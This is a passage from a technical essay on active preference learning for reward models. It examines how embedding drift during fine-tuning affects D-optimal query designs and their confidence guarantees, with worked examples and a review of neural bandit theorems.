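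### Very wide networks and ordinary ones

Some theory suggests that retraining should barely change the embeddings when the last hidden layer is wide. In this theory, the score is usually a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer's m units, divided by √m. Training on one label changes each unit's output by an amount proportional to 1/√m. These changes all push the score in the same direction, so their combined effect on it does not shrink as m grows. Up to constants, fitting the labels changes each unit's output by about a tenth of its size when m is 100, and by about a hundredth when m is 10,000.

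With enough width and small enough steps, a network's gradient features stay nearly constant throughout training, so the network behaves like a linear model in its initial gradient features. The inner product of these features for any two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel. This near-constancy doesn't justify a last-layer design, because the lower layers still contribute to the score through many tiny changes in the embedding features that add up along θ. A last-layer design leaves out that contribution, however little each feature moves.

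In *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) checked whether the kernel stays constant during training in networks of ordinary size. They picked two inputs from the Statlog shuttle data, each with nine measurements from a space-shuttle flight, and trained networks with 50, 100, 500 and 1,024 units to predict which of seven answers would earn a reward. Every 50 training steps they recomputed the kernel between each input and itself and between the two inputs, and they averaged the curves over ten runs.

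The kernel changed less in the wider networks, but it still changed over a significant part of training. The test covers only two inputs from one small dataset, and it is indirect evidence about the last layer because it tracks the gradients of all the weights. But Riquelme and colleagues had already seen last-layer features change in standard networks, so they recomputed the features of all stored data after each round of training.

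Language models are much wider than these networks, and developers fine-tune them with small steps, so the theory might fit them better. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) examined when fine-tuning on 14 language tasks behaves as if the kernel were fixed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation without measuring how close.

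A weaker property, that the relative influence of one training example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, may hold more widely. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence for this in language models, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar result. If so, a developer could work out from the starting model which pairs a label will affect most. The embeddings can still move, though, because small changes in a constant direction add up.

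### Fine-tuning can distort good features

Drift is harder to deal with because it often moves some embeddings differently from others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) shows why, using a linear backbone and a linear head trained on numerical targets with squared loss. The gradient for the backbone is zero in every direction perpendicular to the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of perpendicular inputs unchanged, but the same head has to work for both.

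The same thing happens with preferences, where it depends on which pairs the raters see. Suppose a reward model has a single feature, b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × clarity, with b₁ and b₂ both starting at 1. The true reward is accuracy plus clarity, so the feature is already correct, but the head weight θ starts at 0.2 when it should be 1. Half the pairs in the pool differ by one unit of accuracy and the other half by one unit of clarity. All of them have z = 1, so a last-layer design rates them equally. The table shows where training in small steps ends up after a very large number of labels.

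| Pairs labelled | b₁ | b₂ | θ | Predicted gap, accuracy pairs | Predicted gap, clarity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with the backbone frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only accuracy pairs | 1.26 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Equal numbers of both | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |

If raters see only accuracy pairs, gradient descent raises θ and b₁ together, keeping θ² − b₁² constant, until their product is 1. b₂ does not change, so the model underrates clarity by 21%. If raters see both accuracy and clarity pairs, the feature merely gets larger and the predictions are right. Last-layer design gives no reason to prefer the second batch to the first.

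The distortion occurs because the head starts at the wrong value. If θ starts at 1, training on the labels does not systematically shift the feature. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend first fitting the head on frozen features, then fine-tuning the whole model.

They tested this on image classifiers. On test images similar to the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and training only the head averaged 82.9%. On images from a different distribution, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and training only the head averaged 66.2%. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network gave the best average on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%.

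On one dataset of animal photographs, they found that the last-layer features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training ones and 0.0167 for the others. Fitting the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001. The original distances differ by only about an eighth, so the linear theory's split between features that move and features that stay fixed shows up only faintly in a deep network. The head's starting point has a much larger effect. A reward model with a randomly initialised head, like that of Asghari and colleagues, starts in the unfavourable case, where the features move more.

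### Measurements on language models

Most studies of drift in language models report centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1 for two sets of embeddings of the same texts. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale (*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2026), so it stays at 1 if fine-tuning only rotates the embedding space.

The late layers, which feed the reward head, change most during fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found this in four language models across all the tasks it tested. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which fine-tuning BERT also mainly changed the top layers.

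How much the embeddings change varies with the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compared embeddings before and after fine-tuning with low-rank updates of different sizes. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA in the final layer stayed high even with the larger updates, but on sentiment and grammaticality tasks it fell as the updates grew.

How much the embeddings change also depends on the training data. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B further on texts in which the researchers had varied words from either one part of speech or all of them. Final-layer similarity to the original model depended strongly on which words they had varied, and was lowest when they had varied all parts of speech. This result most closely matches the claim that the choice of queries determines how the embeddings change.

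*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points the other way. It compares robot-control models built on Llama 2 and finds that those trained on different sets of tasks had nearly the same average last-layer activations, with cosine similarities between 0.973 and 0.992. Switching to a different kind of output head changed the late layers more than switching tasks did. For reward models, this suggests that replacing the next-word output with a scalar head may cause more drift than any choice of pairs. But averages over many inputs can hide differences between individual inputs, which a design depends on.

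Embeddings seem to drift less when the starting model is better suited to the task. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that models given an intermediate round of training on code changed less in their final layer during later fine-tuning than models without it. If this carries over to reward models, a developer who starts from an existing reward model will see less drift than one who starts from a general-purpose model.

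None of these studies measures a reward model. A non-exhaustive literature search found no comparison of a reward model's last-layer embeddings before and after training on preferences. There is some indirect evidence that much of their structure survives. *SteerRM* (2026) analyses a reward model with sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings into interpretable components, that were trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. This approach makes sense only if reward training leaves many of the components in place.

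#### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

Many developers train LoRA adapters instead of fine-tuning the whole model, which one would expect to cause less drift in the embeddings. The search found no direct comparison of embeddings, but two sources compare the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights for 16 steps and found a roughly 1,400-fold difference.

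The two ratios probably differ so much because of the length of training. LoRA represents each weight change as the product of two thin matrices, one of which normally starts at zero, so the first steps have almost no effect. We can't infer much about the embeddings from either ratio, because a small weight change along one direction can move an embedding as far as a large, scattered one. If both methods fit the same labels equally well, they must have changed the scores by similar amounts.

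### Effective rank under a scalar head

Drift can also reduce the number of directions in which the embeddings vary (their effective rank). Under the linear-layer formula above, each label moves embeddings only along θ. If training also includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, the embeddings' components in other directions fade, while training on the labels keeps replenishing the component along θ.

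Researchers have observed the end point of this process in networks trained to predict numbers. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that last-layer features collapse onto as many directions as there are target numbers. With a single score, they collapse onto one direction, which lines up with the head's weights. The paper's theory predicts no collapse without regularisation. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same collapse in layers below the last one. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) reports a related result for networks that model a simulated environment. A single-number target gave the features one useful direction, and a four-dimensional target gave them four. Putting more weight on the single number did not make up the difference.

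In a fully collapsed reward model, every feature difference would point along θ and differ only in length. A D-optimal design would then select pairs with a predicted gap of about 2.4, as in the first section, and could not distinguish a question about tone from one about accuracy. Collapse also tends to accompany worse predictions on new data, according to *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025).

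Reward models probably do not collapse this far. The collapse results come from regression with squared loss instead of Bradley–Terry comparisons, and developers usually train reward models only briefly. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) argues that a reward model's hidden states still contain much that the score leaves out, but it bases a training method on this idea and does not measure the rank. Partial collapse seems more likely, and it may further reduce a rank that is already low in language models. *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that the effective rank of token embeddings falls or stays low in the deeper layers of four models with seven to nine billion weights.

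### Measuring drift for a design

The distance between old and new vectors is a poor measure of drift for design purposes. If developers retrain a head from a new random start, its hidden units end up in a different order, so the old and new vectors can be far apart even if the units as a group carry the same information. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is unaffected by this reordering, but it can change when the embeddings are multiplied by a general invertible matrix, such as one that stretches some directions more than others.

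A better way to compare the old and new embeddings is to compare the score gaps that a linear head can produce from each. For n pairs that raters have not labelled, the feature differences under the two models form two n × d matrices, Z_old and Z_new. The column space of each matrix is the set of all score gaps that a linear head θ can produce on those pairs. If Z_new = Z_old Q for an invertible Q, the two column spaces are identical.

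1. Find an orthonormal basis for the columns of each matrix, for example with a singular value decomposition.
2. Multiply the transpose of one basis by the other.
3. Take the singular values of the product, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces.

Kumar and colleagues use the largest principal angle to describe how a backbone lines up with its training data, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses the same calculation to compare weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. The average squared cosine is a convenient summary, equal to the average share of variance explained when the old features predict the new ones by linear regression, after rescaling the new ones to be uncorrelated and equally variable. The matrices should not be centred first, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of z.

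Two artificial cases with 64 features show how far CKA, calculated on the same uncentred matrices, can be from this measure.

| What retraining does | CKA | Average squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches one of 64 equally variable directions tenfold | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Keeps one direction that varies ten times as much as the rest, and replaces the other 63 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

In the first case, a linear head can produce exactly the same scores as before, even though CKA is very low. Reward training could easily cause this kind of change, since it tends to stretch the embeddings along θ. In the second case, CKA is nearly 1, although almost everything a design could measure is new.

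In the five-pair example, the drift after labelling pair A is exactly a multiplication by an invertible matrix, so the measured drift is zero. In the accuracy and clarity example, the two kinds of pair had the same feature difference before training and have differences of 1.26 and 1 afterwards, so no single multiplier can produce both. The angle between the spaces is still less than 7 degrees, so a predicted gap can be off by 21% even when the angle is small.

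The number of pairs n must be much larger than the number of features d, because two unrelated d-dimensional spaces have an average squared cosine of d/n. Pairs that share a prompt are not all independent. In the pools that Shen and colleagues use, the score gaps of the 45 pairs for a prompt depend on only nine independent numbers, so a round of 500 prompts contains 4,500 independent comparisons. That is plenty for their 64 features, but with a 4,096-entry embedding, two unrelated sets of features would have an average squared cosine of about 0.91.

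The measure weights all directions equally, even those with almost no variance, so it makes sense to drop the lowest-variance directions before computing it. Fitting Q by regression on half of the pairs and computing the errors z_new − Qᵀz_old on the other half can show which pairs drifted. Retraining the same starting model on a designed batch and on a random batch of equal size would show how much of the drift comes from the design. Each batch needs several seeds because two runs on identical labels will also differ.

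## Whether a design computed on old features keeps its guarantee

The theorems behind optimal design assume that developers use the same features to choose the pairs and to fit θ. Retraining the lower layers changes those features. A design that was optimal for the old embeddings may remain optimal or become nearly useless, depending on how the embeddings change.

### One guarantee in full

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* builds on a confidence bound for logistic regression that Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model*. The bound limits the error in the predicted score gap for a single pair.

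Let θ* be the true weights and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate after t labels, with no penalty on large weights. Let H be the information matrix computed at θ*, k the number of distinct feature differences among the labelled pairs, and δ the probability of failure that the developer accepts (at most 1/e). All feature differences have length at most 1. Define

γ(d) = 64 (d log 6 + log((2 + k)/δ)).

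Suppose every labelled pair satisfies zᵀH⁻¹z ≤ 1/γ(d). Then for any one pair z, except with probability δ,

|z·θ̂ − z·θ*| ≤ 2.4 √(zᵀH⁻¹z) √(log(2(2 + k)/δ)).

The first square root is the standard deviation of the score gap from the first section. With 10,000 distinct pairs and δ = 0.05, the rest of the right-hand side is 8.6, so the interval extends 8.6 standard deviations on each side, compared with 1.96 under the usual normal approximation. The theorem also includes a second condition, that variances computed at θ̂ lie within a factor of 2.2 of those computed at θ*. Developers need this condition because they never know θ*.

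The bound has five premises:

1. The reward is linear in φ, so some θ* reproduces the raters' preference probabilities exactly.
2. φ is known and fixed before the first label arrives.
3. Developers choose the pairs without seeing their labels.
4. They fit θ̂ in the same φ that they used to choose the pairs.
5. They collect enough labels to bring zᵀH⁻¹z below 1/γ(d) for every labelled pair.

Most methods that work in rounds violate the third premise. For example, a rule that stops asking about a pair once its confidence interval excludes zero will sometimes stop because of a chance run of answers, which then biases the estimate. The design-based algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* avoids this by asking raters every question from the adaptive rounds again and computing the final θ̂ from the second set of answers alone. The pairs still depend on the first answers,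 but the second answers are new, so the theorem applies. This doubles the number of labels in those rounds. The paper's greedy rule doesn't repeat the questions and computes its intervals from adaptively gathered labels, so there the formula is only a heuristic.

### How many labels the bound needs

The fifth premise is easy to check before collecting any data. Multiplying H by its own inverse and taking the trace gives

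Σ p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z = d,

where the sum runs over the t labelled pairs. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the largest zᵀH⁻¹z among them is at least 4d/t. It can be below 1/γ(d) only if

t ≥ 4dγ(d).

The Gemma 2 embeddings in the paper's experiments with human labels have 2,304 entries. For d = 2,304, γ(d) is at least 264,000, and the condition requires at least 2.4 billion labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 per label, so these labels would cost about $3 billion. The bound therefore gives no information at this scale, even if the features never change.

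The guarantee does not help much at smaller scales either. With δ = 0.05, its condition requires about 2 million labels for a 64-entry embedding, and 10,000 labels are enough for at most three dimensions. The paper's 15-dimensional synthetic test used at most 20,000 labels, but the condition requires about 130,000. The algorithm as analysed also starts with a warm-up phase that would have taken more than 5 million labels in that test, whereas the researchers ran a version with a 75-label warm-up.

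Jun and colleagues note that adding a penalty on large weights removes the need for the fifth premise but widens the interval by a factor of √d, which is 48 for d = 2,304. They see no advantage in this over an earlier bound by Faury and colleagues, which holds for all pairs at once and allows adaptive choices but requires a known limit on the length of θ*.

These counts are only what the proof requires. Logistic regression may well behave as the normal approximation predicts with far fewer labels, and the paper's experiments suggest that frozen embeddings are useful with budgets a developer could afford. But if the theorem covers no practical case with fixed features, developers had no guarantee to lose when the features drift. Drift can still undo the reasons to expect a design to be good, which are easier to analyse without the constants.

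### Which premises survive retraining

The table shows what happens to each premise under the three training setups from the first section: (a) a frozen backbone with a linear head, (b) a frozen backbone with a small trained head, and (c) full fine-tuning. The label counts use δ = 0.05 and 10,000 distinct pairs.

| Premise | (a) Frozen backbone, linear head | (b) Frozen backbone, trained head | (c) Full fine-tuning |
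|---|---|---|---|
| Reward linear in φ | Approximately | Approximately | Approximately |
| φ fixed before labelling | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Pairs chosen without seeing labels | Only for designs fixed in advance | Only for designs fixed in advance | Only for designs fixed in advance |
| Same φ for choosing and fitting | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Enough labels | 2.4 billion for 2,304 entries | 2 million for 64 entries | 7.7 billion for 4,096 entries |

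The offline design of Scheid and colleagues meets the second, third and fourth premises if the developer also freezes the backbone. ADPO meets the fourth in theory but not in practice. Kveton and colleagues prove its d/√n bound for a fit on the starting model's features, but developers then train the whole language model.

Recomputing the embeddings after retraining restores the fourth premise, since H and θ̂ then use the same features again. The second premise still fails because the new features depend on the labels, and the theorem requires each label to be independent of the other pairs' features given its own pair.

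Suppose, as an extreme case, that raters answer 125 comparisons by flipping coins. A head with 270,000 weights can memorise the answers by learning a feature that is one unit higher for whichever response won. Fitting a single weight θ to that feature, with λ = 1, gives a predicted score gap of 3.5, and the recomputed H gives this gap a standard deviation of 0.47. The predicted gap is therefore more than seven standard deviations from zero, even though the raters had no preference. This happens because the formula treats the feature as fixed in advance, when it was learned from the same answers. Labels collected after the features stop changing, and used only to fit θ, would not have this problem.

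### Drift that leaves the design optimal

As the first section noted, multiplying every embedding by the same invertible matrix does not change how the determinant ranks designs. To prove this, write z_new = Qz, where Q is the matrix. For any proportions π, the matrix V = Σ π(z) zzᵀ becomes

V_new = Σ π(z) Qz(Qz)ᵀ = QVQᵀ,

and its determinant is det V_new = (det Q)² det V. The factor (det Q)² is the same for every design, so the D-optimal design stays the same.

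The variances don't change either:

z_newᵀ V_new⁻¹ z_new = zᵀQᵀ(Qᵀ)⁻¹V⁻¹Q⁻¹Qz = zᵀV⁻¹z.

If θ changes to (Qᵀ)⁻¹θ to compensate, the factors p(1 − p) stay the same, and both results also hold for H. If retraining also changes the scores, these factors change and the optimal design can change with them, but a design on a frozen backbone has the same problem.

A ridge term breaks the invariance. With λI added, the determinant after retraining is

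det(QHQᵀ + λI) = (det Q)² det(H + λ(QᵀQ)⁻¹).

In the old coordinates, this design has the penalty λ(QᵀQ)⁻¹ instead of λI. The two penalties are equal only if Q is a rotation or a reflection. If Q stretches a direction tenfold, the penalty there falls by a factor of 100, and the greedy rule assigns that direction far more uncertainty than before.

In the five-pair example from the first section, suppose retraining doubles the first entry of every embedding and halves the first entry of θ, from 0.5 to 0.25. No score or prediction changes, but with λ = 1 the gain of pair C rises from 0.99 to 2.04 while that of pair A stays at 1.61. The rule now selects C first.

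One can restore the old choices by using the penalty λQQᵀ in the new coordinates, which requires an estimate of Q. Dropping the ridge term also works, but only if there are at least as many labels as dimensions. Invariance is therefore realistic for a 64-entry head but not for a 4,096-entry embedding with 1,000 labels. For the larger embedding, a stretch along θ, which reward training tends to cause, is enough to change which pairs look informative.

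### How much other drift a design can tolerate

Drift usually moves some pairs differently from others, so no single matrix Q can describe it. Suppose each labelled pair moves by at most ε, so that z_new = z + e with |e| ≤ ε. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the vectors √π(z)·z, so that V = WᵀW. The smallest singular value s of W is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V, and it measures how well the design covers its worst-covered direction.

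Let E be the matrix with rows √π(z)·e. For any vector v of length 1,

|(W + E)v| ≥ |Wv| − |Ev| ≥ s − ε.

The last step holds because |Ev|² = Σ π(z)(e·v)², which is a weighted average of numbers no larger than ε². So the smallest singular value falls by at most ε. If ε < s, the retrained features still give the design some information in every direction.

This tolerance is small in high dimensions. If all feature differences have length at most 1, the d eigenvalues of V add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d and s is at most 1/√d. That bound is 1/8 for a 64-entry embedding and 1/64 for a 4,096-entry one. A design on the larger embedding can lose all coverage of some direction if each pair's feature difference moves by 1.6% of the maximum length. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes s even smaller.

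If the drift is half as large as s, the variance of a pair of length 1 is at most 4/s². With the best possible s, this bound is 4d, four times the Kiefer–Wolfowitz optimum.

The condition ε < s is sufficient, but far from necessary. Doubling every embedding moves a pair of length 1 by a distance of 1, well beyond the tolerance, and does no harm. More generally, one can first fit the best invertible matrix and count only what is left over. Write z_new = Q(z + r), and let η be the largest value of √(rᵀV⁻¹r) over the labelled pairs. The argument above, with lengths measured this way, gives

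V_new ≥ (1 − η)² QVQᵀ in every direction,

so retraining multiplies the variance of any fixed combination of features by at most 1/(1 − η)². In these units, the average squared length of a labelled pair is exactly d. The remainder r must therefore still be small, with a length below 1 when a typical pair has a length of 64, but harmless stretches no longer count against the design.

The worst case also requires all the pairs to drift together in the direction the design covers worst. If 10,000 equally weighted pairs in 4,096 dimensions instead drift in independent random directions, the largest possible |Ev| is about 0.026ε by random matrix theory, and the tolerance rises from 0.016 to about 0.6.

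Actual drift probably lies between these extremes. In the linear-layer example of the previous section, a gradient step moves every embedding along θ, so the drifts don't average out. But they leave the information about every direction perpendicular to θ unchanged. Drift hurts a design when it makes two separate directions look alike, and whether this happens depends on later training steps and on the deeper layers.

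### A three-pair example

Suppose the pool has three pairs with two-entry embeddings, and p(1 − p) is the same for all of them.

| Pair | z before retraining | z after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| c | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) |

Before retraining, c looks like a comparison of two nearly identical responses, so the D-optimal design gives it no labels and splits them equally between a and b. V is then diagonal with entries of 0.5, and the variance zᵀV⁻¹z is 2 for a and b and 0.04 for c. The largest variance equals the number of dimensions, which is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition for an optimal design.

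After retraining, a and b point in nearly the same direction. For example, the responses in a might differ in accuracy and those in b in tone, and the retrained model might treat both differences mostly as signs of general quality. The responses in c now differ strongly in something that the old embedding barely captured.

With half the labels on each of two pairs, det V is a quarter of the squared determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix that contains the two vectors. For a and b, this is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The best design for the new features gives half the labels to a and half to c, with 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.2025. (The variance of b under this design is 1.57, below 2, which confirms that it is optimal.) The usual measure of D-efficiency takes the ratio of the determinants to the power 1/d. Here it is

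√(0.0025 / 0.2025) = 1/9.

The old design would need nine times as many labels to match the determinant of the new optimum. The loss is much larger for pair c, which equals −7.9a + 9b in the new features. Its variance under the old design is 2 × (7.9² + 9²), or about 287, while the optimal design guarantees a variance of at most 2. With 1,000 labels and p(1 − p) = 0.25, the estimated score gap for c has a standard deviation of 1.07 under the old design, compared with 0.09 under the optimal one. The optimal design would need only about seven labels to estimate this gap as precisely as the old design does with 1,000.

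Random selection would have done much better.

| Share of labels | D-efficiency before | D-efficiency after | Variance of c after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a, half b | 1.00 | 0.11 | 287 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| Half a, half c | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

Spreading the labels evenly loses a third of the efficiency if the features stay the same and a tenth if they change. The concentrated design avoids the first loss but can lose eight ninths of the efficiency if the features change. Feature drift is therefore another reason to spread queries, in addition to those that earlier sections gave for rewards that are not linear in the embedding.

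The example is extreme because b moves by 1.27 while s was only 0.71, so the perturbation bound gives no guarantee. It also has only two dimensions, so the design can lose only one direction. In a larger embedding, a design might lose only a few of its directions, and its D-efficiency would fall much less, but pairs that depend on the lost directions could still have variances as large as c's.

Checking only the labelled pairs would not reveal the problem. The matrix Q with columns (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) maps the old a and b exactly to the new ones, so their drift looks like a harmless change of coordinates. If c had followed the same matrix, it would have moved to (0.19, 0.01) and kept its variance of 0.04. The problem arises because c, which was not labelled, moved differently, so a test for drift has to include unlabelled pairs from the pool.

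### Theorems for networks that keep training

Three results give guarantees for neural networks retrained during query selection, but all three rely on networks so wide that training hardly changes the features.

#### Last-layer features

Xu and colleagues' Neural-LinUCB is close to what a developer of reward models would want, although it receives numerical rewards instead of comparisons and picks the action with the highest plausible reward according to the last layer. It retrains the network at regular intervals, always from the same random starting weights. It computes each φφᵀ with the current network, adds it to its matrix, and never recomputes it, so the matrix mixes features from several versions of the network.

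The regret of Xu and colleagues' algorithm after T rounds has a bound with two parts. One grows like √T, as it would with fixed features. The other comes from learning the features and grows like T/m^(1/6), where m is the width of the hidden layers. It also depends on how far the network's predictions are from the true rewards, which Xu and colleagues assume stays bounded. To keep the second part down to √T, the network needs a width of at least T³, so a layer with 4,096 units is wide enough for 16 rounds.

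The proof also requires the network's width to exceed the 18th power of the number of rounds between retrainings, times other factors. The experiments used 100 rounds between retrainings, so that power alone is 10³⁶. The step size of gradient descent must also shrink like 1/T^5.5, where T is the number of rounds. For the experiments' 15,000 rounds, the step size would have to be below 10⁻³⁰, unless an unspecified constant in the bound is enormous.

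Under these conditions, the features cannot move far. The proof bounds the total movement of the lower weights by a distance proportional to 1/(√m · T · n^4.5), where n is the number of gradient steps, and the gradient of the features by something proportional to √m. Multiplying these bounds gives a limit on how far the features can change, and the width m cancels. For T = 15,000 rounds and n = 1,000 steps, this limit is less than 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring constants. The random starting weights are also arranged in opposite pairs that cancel, so every feature starts at exactly zero and stays almost exactly there in the regime the theorem covers.

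The experiments used a very different regime from the theorem's, with a width of 2,000 and a step size of 10⁻⁵. Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, Neural Linear and a linear method on three datasets. On one of them, Statlog, it finished in 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB. These results are good evidence that last-layer selection can work while the features change, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

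#### Gradient features and comparisons

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models comparisons directly, using the Bradley–Terry model and a network retrained on all the answers so far. In each round, its main algorithm compares the response with the highest predicted reward to the one with the highest plausible reward. It measures uncertainty with gradient features computed at the network's initial random weights, so these features stay fixed as the network is retrained.

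Their confidence bound does not need two of the five premises. Choices may depend on earlier answers, because the proof requires only that the noise in each new answer is unpredictable from the past. The reward may also be any bounded function that the initial gradient features can represent, which for a wide enough network includes every function on the pool. However, the interval's width depends on √d̃, where the effective dimension d̃ is the log-determinant of the information from comparing every pair in every round. Regret grows like d̃√T, so it is sublinear only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T.

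The bound has an extra error term because the network is not exactly linear in its initial gradient features. To make this term negligible, the width must exceed a constant times T¹⁴ and powers of the depth, where T is the number of comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, T¹⁴ is 10⁴². A layer with 4,096 units is wider than T¹⁴ only when T = 1.

The proof that the weights stay close to their starting point takes a few lines. With the initial weights, every score is zero, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and each label adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. The loss is divided by m and includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the initial weights. Training can only reduce the total, so after t labels the penalty is at most 0.69t/m, and the weights have moved by at most

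√(1.39 t/(mλ)).

This distance shrinks as the network width m increases, but the gradient of the score grows like √m, so the score can still change by an amount of order √(t/λ).

The gradient features change by a fraction of order m^(−1/6) (t/λ)^(1/3), times a power of the depth. To keep this change to 1% with t = 1,000 labels, λ = 1 and a depth of 2, the network would need more than 10²³ units, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

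Verma, Dai and colleagues ran their experiments with two hidden layers of 50 units. In every round they recomputed the gradient features of all pairs, past and new, with the current weights instead of keeping the initial features. They found lower regret than with three linear methods on artificial rewards such as 10(x·θ)² and cos(3x·θ). A score that is linear in x cannot represent either function, so the comparison tests nonlinearity more than how the algorithm handles drift.

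#### Collecting a dataset

Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapt the approach to collecting preference data. Their method, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses, again judged by the initial gradient features, and then picks two responses to it as in the earlier algorithm. Like Scheid and colleagues, they measure success by the largest shortfall in true reward across prompts, and they give a rate of √(d̃/T) under the same width conditions.

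This rate depends on a lemma that seems to contain a mistake. According to the lemma, the uncertainty about every pair shrinks like 1/√T, with a constant that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix Σ_max. But Σ_max is only an upper bound on the average zzᵀ of the selected pairs. If the algorithm always selected a pair with z = (1, 0), the identity matrix would be a valid Σ_max, and the lemma would imply that the uncertainty about a pair with z = (0, 1) also shrinks, even though the labels contain no information about it. The proof needs a lower bound on the average zzᵀ instead.

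Even with that correction, the rate is hard to reconcile with the width conditions. The average of zzᵀ over a finite pool has rank at most the number of pairs, so if the network has more weights than the pool has pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the lemma gives no rate. A network of width T¹⁴ has more weights than any practical pool has pairs.

The experiments again used 50 units per layer and artificial rewards, and Neural-ADB had the smallest worst-case shortfall on most of the reward functions. The table compares the three results and omits constants, logarithms and depth from the width conditions.

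| Method | Features that guide the choice | Stated guarantee | Width needed for T labels | Width in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-LinUCB | Last layer, as of each round | Regret of order √T | T³ | 2,000 |
| Neural dueling bandits | Gradients at the initial weights | Regret of order d̃√T | T¹⁴ | 50 |
| Neural-ADB | Gradients at the initial weights | Largest shortfall of order √(d̃/T) | T¹⁴ | 50 |

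All three proofs also assume that training starts from random weights and a score of zero for every input, which is not true of a pretrained backbone. A similar proof might work for training that starts from pretrained weights, but it would still require the features to barely change. Developers train the backbone because they want its features to change. Where these theorems apply, a linear model fit on the network's initial gradient features would predict preferences about as well as the retrained network.

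## Updating the design as the embeddings change

Developers who retrain the backbone want its features to change, so they need to keep the design useful as that happens. They can correct the information matrix for pairs that raters have already labelled, choose the next pairs differently, or stop the features from changing.

### Leaving old features in the matrix

The easiest option is to leave every contribution to the matrix as it was first computed, as Neural-LinUCB does. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) does the same for comparisons. Its algorithm retrains a network on all the answers so far, refits θ with the lower layers held fixed, and adds each new pair's z to a last-layer matrix.

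The proof puts the error from the changing features into a separate bias term and shows that this term stays small if the network is wide enough. The required width is of order T⁶ for T comparisons, which is 4,096 units for four comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The experiments used a width of 100. The algorithm had lower regret than two linear methods and the neural dueling bandits algorithm on three artificial rewards, but these comparisons do not measure how much recomputing the features would have helped.

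Their matrix also divides each zzᵀ by p(1 − p), whereas the information matrix H multiplies by it. A pair predicted at 98% therefore counts about 13 times as much as a pair predicted at 50%, although under the Bradley–Terry model it carries about a thirteenth of the information. The weighting did well in a test with deterministic preferences, but it may do worse with human raters, whose answers are noisy.

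Nabati and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on eleven bandit problems with numerical rewards. In the table, a score of 0 means performance equal to random choice, and 1 means performance equal to the best method on each problem.

| What the algorithm does after the features change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeps all past data and recomputes its features | 0.914 |
| Keeps 100 examples per action and adjusts the matrix by likelihood matching (explained below) | 0.917 |
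| Keeps 100 examples per action and carries the old matrix over unchanged | 0.832 |
| Keeps 100 examples per action and rebuilds the matrix from those alone | 0.588 |

Carrying the old matrix over did much better than discarding it. On nine of the eleven problems, it came within 0.05 of recomputing everything. The gap in the averages comes from the other two, where it scored about 0.41 lower. On one, a truck maintenance problem, random choice scores 4,663 of a possible 5,000 points, so the 0.41 difference is at most 140 points. On the other, an epilepsy dataset, likelihood matching also scored far below full recomputation, so the small memory or the different training schedule may explain much of the loss.

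Stale features usually did little harm in small networks. This is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that failing to update the matrix does not necessarily ruin the design.

### Re-embedding every labelled pair

The direct fix is to run every labelled pair through the retrained model, recompute its z and p, and rebuild H from the new values. Riquelme and colleagues did this in their bandit experiments.

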